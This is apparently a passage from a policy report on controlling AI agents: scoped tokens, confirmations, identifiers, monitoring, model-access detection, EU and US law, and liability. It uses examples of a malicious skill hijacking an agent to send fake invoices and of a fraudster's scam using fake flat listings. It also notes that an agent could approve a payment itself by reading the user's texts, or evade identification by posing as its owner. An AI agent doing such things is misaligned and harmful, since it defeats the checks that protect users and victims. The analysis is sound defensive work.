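The agent still can't collect a deposit alone. It needs a website to carry the listings, an email account to answer tenants and a bank to receive the money. These services run on other companies' computers, and those companies can refuse a request, delay it or ask who is making it.

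### Limits an online service can set

A service can give an agent less power than the person whose account it uses. Many services do this with OAuth, a common standard for connecting one program to an account on another:

1. The agent program sends the user to the service's own login page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in there and approves the list, so the agent program never sees the password.
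3. The service issues an access token, which works only for those permissions and only for a limited time, often about an hour.
4. When the token expires, the agent program requests another. The user can cancel the arrangement at any time.

Email, calendar and code-hosting services have issued such tokens for years, but the permissions are often too broad for an agent. Gmail has separate permissions for reading and sending mail, but the permission an app needs to label messages also lets it send them. Marta's agent only has to read and label her mail, yet its Gmail token would also let it send mail. She would need a credential broker to block requests to send.

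*Spending limits* cap how much money an agent can lose. Some card companies already offer virtual cards with a maximum per purchase or per month. *Rate limits* cap how many requests, messages or listings an account can submit in a given time. Large services commonly use them because ordinary scripts can also flood a website.

*Confirmation* holds an irreversible action until the account's owner approves it. EU law requires this for most online payments, and the bank has to tie the approval to the exact amount and recipient, so if a malicious skill changed the recipient afterwards, the payment would need a new approval. The request for approval has to reach the user by a route the agent can't use. If the bank texts a code and the agent can read the user's texts, the agent can approve the payment itself.

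An approval shows only that someone agreed. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes also requiring evidence from independent sources. The agent declares a proposed action, and a central hub replies with a random identifier for that action and a list of the required evidence. The agent collects the evidence as signed statements, each containing the identifier and an expiry time. The hub then checks the signatures, applies fixed rules, and either carries out the action or gives the agent a narrowly scoped token for it.

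In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent can release new software only if signed statements from separate systems confirm that it passed its tests, that at least two people approved the code and that a security scan found no serious flaws. The agent can't forge these statements because it doesn't hold the signing keys. A listing site could similarly require a statement from the land registry that the advertiser owns the flat. Salfeld-Nebgen's system is still only a proof of concept, and it can't detect a dishonest purpose, so a fraudster who owned one real flat could pass the check and take deposits from 30 tenants.

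These controls do more for an honest account holder than for the fraudster's victims:

| Control | If a malicious skill takes over Marta's agent | If the operator is the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring tokens | Limit what the skill can do in her account | Little effect, because the fraudster approves the permissions |
| Spending limits | Cap her loss | Little effect, because the tenants are the ones paying |
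| Rate limits | Slow a flood of messages | Slow the fraud, unless the fraudster has many accounts |
| Confirmation | Lets her stop a payment she didn't want | Little effect, because the tenants believe the flat is real |
| Independent evidence | Stops actions that lack it | Stops listings for flats the fraudster doesn't own |

Rate limits work better against the fraudster when accounts cost more. If the site allows each account three new listings a day, posting 300 a day takes 100 accounts, which would cost $10 at 10 cents each. Requiring a different verified identity for each account would make them far more expensive, but honest landlords would have to hand over their documents too.

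### Asking agents to identify themselves

A service could set different limits for agents if it knew which visitors were agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to provide that kind of information: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper mainly concerns agents that a company, which it calls the deployer, runs for its users.

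An *agent identifier* shows others that they are dealing with an agent. It can be as simple as an extra line in a web request. A more specific identifier singles out one agent and links to an "agent card", which might list the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, its safety test results and the people responsible for it. Someone has to decide which actions need an identifier and who may see it. For example, a bank might need to see the identifier on a payment, while the shop receiving the money might not.

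Chan and colleagues describe how this could help with a financial scam. A regulator receives complaints, finds the agent's identifier in the transaction records and looks up its card. The regulator then asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. In the fake flats case, the last step would fail even if the agent had an identifier, because the only deployer is the fraudster.

In *real-time monitoring*, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause suspicious ones until the user approves them, much as banks suspend a card. The software doesn't have to store what it checks, which matters to customers who don't want a company keeping their data. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap. It can also reveal patterns across accounts, such as 100 new accounts posting almost the same listing for a two-bedroom flat, when any one of those listings would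 be unremarkable by itself.

*Activity logs* help people investigate what an agent has done. A deployer's log can cover everything the agent did, while an online service can record only its own dealings with the agent. When the agent is fully local, the services' logs may be the only ones the operator can't edit. An investigator would have to combine the logs from the listing site, the email company and the bank.

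Some hosted agents already identify themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, and websites can check the signatures against a key OpenAI publishes. An OpenClaw user could sign requests too, but a signature from an unknown key only lets a website recognize repeat visits by the same key-holder.

### Agents with no company behind them

Chan and colleagues also suggest two groups that could enforce rules on agents people run themselves. Companies that rent out computing power could look for customers running agents on a large scale and ask them to prove that they use identifiers or monitoring. This wouldn't affect someone using a graphics card at home. Online services could refuse agents without an approved identifier. A bank, for example, could accept payment requests only from agents run by companies it trusts.

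A local agent can get around such a rule by using its owner's browser and passing as the owner. Chan and colleagues suggest better tests for telling people from software, or requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, though they warn that agents may forge or steal identity documents. They also expect many developers to use the interfaces that services build for software, because these are easier than operating a web page. That gives honest developers a reason to cooperate, but fraudsters will tolerate the extra work of using web pages.

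Requiring identification can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those agents even if they logged everything or worked badly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identification only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or for business use. They also suggest free, automatic certificates, modelled on those from the non-profit Let's Encrypt, which helped make encrypted websites normal. Free certificates would let independent agents keep using online services, but fraudsters could get them as easily as anyone else.

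A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thinks trying to tell agents from people is futile, and would apply the same security checks to both. This is persuasive for fraud. A tenant who loses a deposit to a scam is no better off if a person wrote the emails, and a bank can verify who owns an account without knowing what software the owner uses. The best argument for identifying agents is that one person can use them to hold thousands of conversations at once, but rate limits on verified people would address much of that problem too.

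### Model access as a detection point

An online service sees only the part of a fraud that reaches it, but a model provider can see the agent's instructions for the whole scheme. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that access to models offers the most reliable way to detect AI systems operating outside human control. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

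Their argument starts from hardware. According to the director, a model near the frontier needs at least eight to 16 graphics processors, and some designs need 72 or more. Few organisations run such systems, so an agent that depends on one has to send its reasoning through one of a few companies, even if it can disguise its behaviour on websites. Another interviewee said that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected this to push more people towards hosted models.

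In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model after training, and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already run. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None was adequate against a capable state running its own models.

The argument holds for an agent that needs a frontier model, but the fake-flat scam doesn't need one. The agent has to write convincing emails, fill in forms and keep track of who has paid. A local model like Hegghammer's could probably do most of that, despite the interviewees' doubts about home hardware. Higher memory prices may slow the spread of local models, but they don't affect computers people already own.

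An operator who wants a stronger model can also rent an open-weight model from a company that promises not to keep prompts, or buy access through somebody else's account. The provider can still run its classifiers on requests from a resold account, but it doesn't know who sent them. If it closes the account, the reseller's customers can move to another account.

Monitoring model access is therefore a good way to find an agent attempting something that only the best models can do, but it is poorly suited to finding ordinary fraud. Bollinger and colleagues partly concede this for fully local agents. They add that the companies with the best view of model traffic are not the ones watching for loss of control, and they call for formal arrangements to share data.

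Complaints from people who deal with locally run agents may be the only outside evidence of what those agents do. Public databases of AI incidents accept such reports, but no government or company has committed to investigating them. A defrauded tenant, for example, may not know that an agent was involved, and would be more likely to complain to the listing site or the police than to one of these databases.

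### Attacks with open models in late 2026

Criminals are already combining agents with models that no provider controls. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November of a marked rise since September in attacks using automated hacking tools. Developers had built these tools to test organisations' defences, but attackers were pairing them with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers.

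The most prominent tool, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. According to the NCSC, such tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run on a large scale.

The warning shows that unwilling operators are a present problem, but Martin doesn't say how many attacks there were, how many used open models, or whether those models ran on the attackers' own machines. Some may have run on rented servers, where a hosting company could have intervened.

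The NCSC also found that the tools exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A company that installs updates and protects its keys is safer whichever model the attacker uses, and doesn't have to identify the attacker first. The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. Good security does less for the would-be tenants, because they send the money themselves and the fraudster doesn't break into anything.

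### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are already crimes, whatever software the criminal uses. Newer laws mostly place duties on the companies that make software and AI models.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware products. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but manufacturers have had to report serious security problems since 11 September 2026. They send these reports to national response teams through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

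According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer that learns of a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both counted from when it learned of the incident. Its final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. If the problem is a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

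These deadlines run only from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so they wouldn't have shortened the 22 days before anyone noticed the Paperclip clones. They could help after discovery, because the national team that receives a report passes it to its counterparts in other affected countries. ENISA also plans to let anyone submit voluntary reports, including about near misses, so marketplaces and outside researchers could report too.

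The Act's treatment of open-source software depends on who controls a project and whether they make money from it. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the law firm Hogan Lovells says, responsibility lies with whoever publishes and controls the project, not with a volunteer who only has permission to change the code. Free software can still count as commercial if its publisher sells services around it, but a project funded only by voluntary donations probably doesn't, according to the compliance company Sorena.

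OpenClaw's foundation may therefore be an *open-source software steward*, the Act's term for an organisation that provides lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards don't have to report until 11 December 2027. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would count as a manufacturer, and manufacturers already have to report.

The Act generally doesn't treat a site as a distributor if it only hosts free software in an open repository, and it doesn't cover a hobbyist who gives away a skill. It isn't clear whether the Act applies to a skill that is sold but contains only written instructions, because the Act defines software as computer code. Even where the Act applies, the publisher of a malicious skill is unlikely to report it.

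It is also unclear what happens to a manufacturer that fails to report now. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* notes that the Act's fines appear to apply only from December 2027 and reports finding no official guidance on enforcement before then.

### The EU AI Act and general-purpose agents

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who gets into a school. Classification depends partly on what the provider intends the system to do, which is hard to determine for an agent with so many possible uses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't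 be enough if the provider's other materials suggested such uses.

This could affect OpenClaw, because the Act exempts most free and open-source systems but not high-risk ones. The foundation might have to exclude high-risk uses explicitly. If somebody still used OpenClaw to select students, that person could take on the provider's duties. The high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

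People who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties as users under the Act. The fraudster can't claim that exemption, since fraud for profit isn't a personal activity, but the Act contains little about deliberate misuse. A voluntary code of practice covers misuse more fully. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models who follow it assess risks such as cyberattacks, including when a model works as part of an agent, and take steps against misuse. A developer can do both before releasing an open-weight model, but can't supervise the copies people download.

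Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act works poorly for agents because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company's role is clear. With OpenClaw, for example, installing a new skill can change what the agent does after release, and the model, the agent program and the skill may come from three parties who have never been in contact.

### US proposals and official warnings about agents

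In the United States, three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026 target the developers of frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models. They could affect how a developer tests an open-weight model before release, but they don't focus on the people who maintain agent programs or who write or host skills.

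China has restricted OpenClaw in state offices. Britain and its intelligence partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have published non-binding advice for organisations that adopt agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the advice warns against giving agents overly broad access and notes that they can act faster than people can review their actions.

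| Measure | Who has duties | Who is mostly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers; open-source stewards from December 2027 | Hobbyist skill authors, sites that only host free software, users |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; providers and professional users of high-risk systems | Private users, skill authors, marketplaces |
| US proposals | Developers of frontier models | Agent-program maintainers, marketplaces, skill authors, users |
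| China's OpenClaw restriction | Government agencies, state-run companies and their staff | Private users, OpenClaw's maintainers, skill authors |

The most important omission from these measures is skill marketplaces. ClawHub and skills.sh can remove a malicious skill for every future user, but none of the measures clearly requires them to scan skills or tell other marketplaces what they have removed.

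### Who should pay when an agent causes harm

Suppose a malicious skill makes Marta's agent send one of her customers a fake invoice, and the customer pays €4,000 to a stranger. The skill's author is to blame but may be impossible to find. The customer could try to recover the money from Marta, OpenClaw's foundation, ClawHub or the company that made the model.

The case for holding Marta responsible is that she chose the agent, gave it access to her mailbox and installed the skill. She could also have stopped it from sending mail. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how agency law, the body of rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, could apply to AI. Under those rules, an employer is often liable for what an employee does at work, even if the employer didn't order it. Applying the same principle to AI agents would give users a reason to be careful and protect volunteers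 who give their software away.

The opposing case is that Marta had no realistic way to prevent the harm, since expert reviewers and scanners miss malicious skills too. Kolt doubts that ordinary supervision will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software companies have sometimes shifted risks onto their users, which works badly when those users have little practical control. The foundation could turn the sandbox on by default for everyone, and a marketplace could remove the skill. Making them pay for the harm would encourage them to take these steps, and a company that charges for its product could spread the cost across its customers.

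A new EU directive on product liability partly supports the second side. It is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a company that sells a defective agent could have to pay even if it wasn't careless. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers only injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not purely financial losses. If a skill deleted Marta's family photos, she might have a claim against a company that had sold her the agent. Her customer probably couldn't use the directive to recover the €4,000.

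In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make model developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. That might help Marta's customer, but a court would have to decide whether an action counts as unintended when the instruction came from a malicious skill. Chan and colleagues suggest a softer approach, in which people who run their own agents would face less liability if they used identifiers or kept logs.

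The fairest defendant is probably a business that knew about the danger and could have acted, such as a company that sells a preconfigured agent with the sandbox off, or a marketplace that keeps offering a skill after a credible warning. The case for suing a volunteer whose code someone else packaged and sold is much weaker.

None of these rules would do much to stop the flat fraudster, who is already liable to every tenant and hopes not to be found.

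### Whether to limit open-weight releases

If nobody can supervise a model after its release, governments could restrict the release. The strongest argument for this is that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that hosts a model can still fix a flaw or close an account. Users can also train away a model's safeguards, though Ansari finds that controls on outside platforms can survive this. A developer who publishes a dangerous model therefore imposes a risk on people who had no say.

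The strongest argument against restrictions is that they would mainly affect law-abiding people. Researchers, small companies and people with private files would lose models they can run without anyone's permission, while criminals could keep their existing copies or buy access from illegal resellers. Several leading open-weight models come from China, so American or European rules wouldn't stop their development. Restrictions would also give more power to the few companies that host the best models. Ansari reviews work arguing that limiting access to open models without also governing hardware moves the risk elsewhere.

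Opponents of restricting new releases have the better case when it comes to models that already run on home computers. Those models are good enough for the flat fraud, and a restriction wouldn't remove them from anyone's disk. Banks, listing sites and the police are better placed to stop that kind of crime.

Limits are easier to justify for a future model with much more dangerous abilities than any current open model, such as finding serious new flaws in widely used software. Testing it before release could reveal the danger while the developer still controls the weights, and delaying the release would give software companies time to use similar models to find and fix the flaws first. Users would then have to install the fixes promptly, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.
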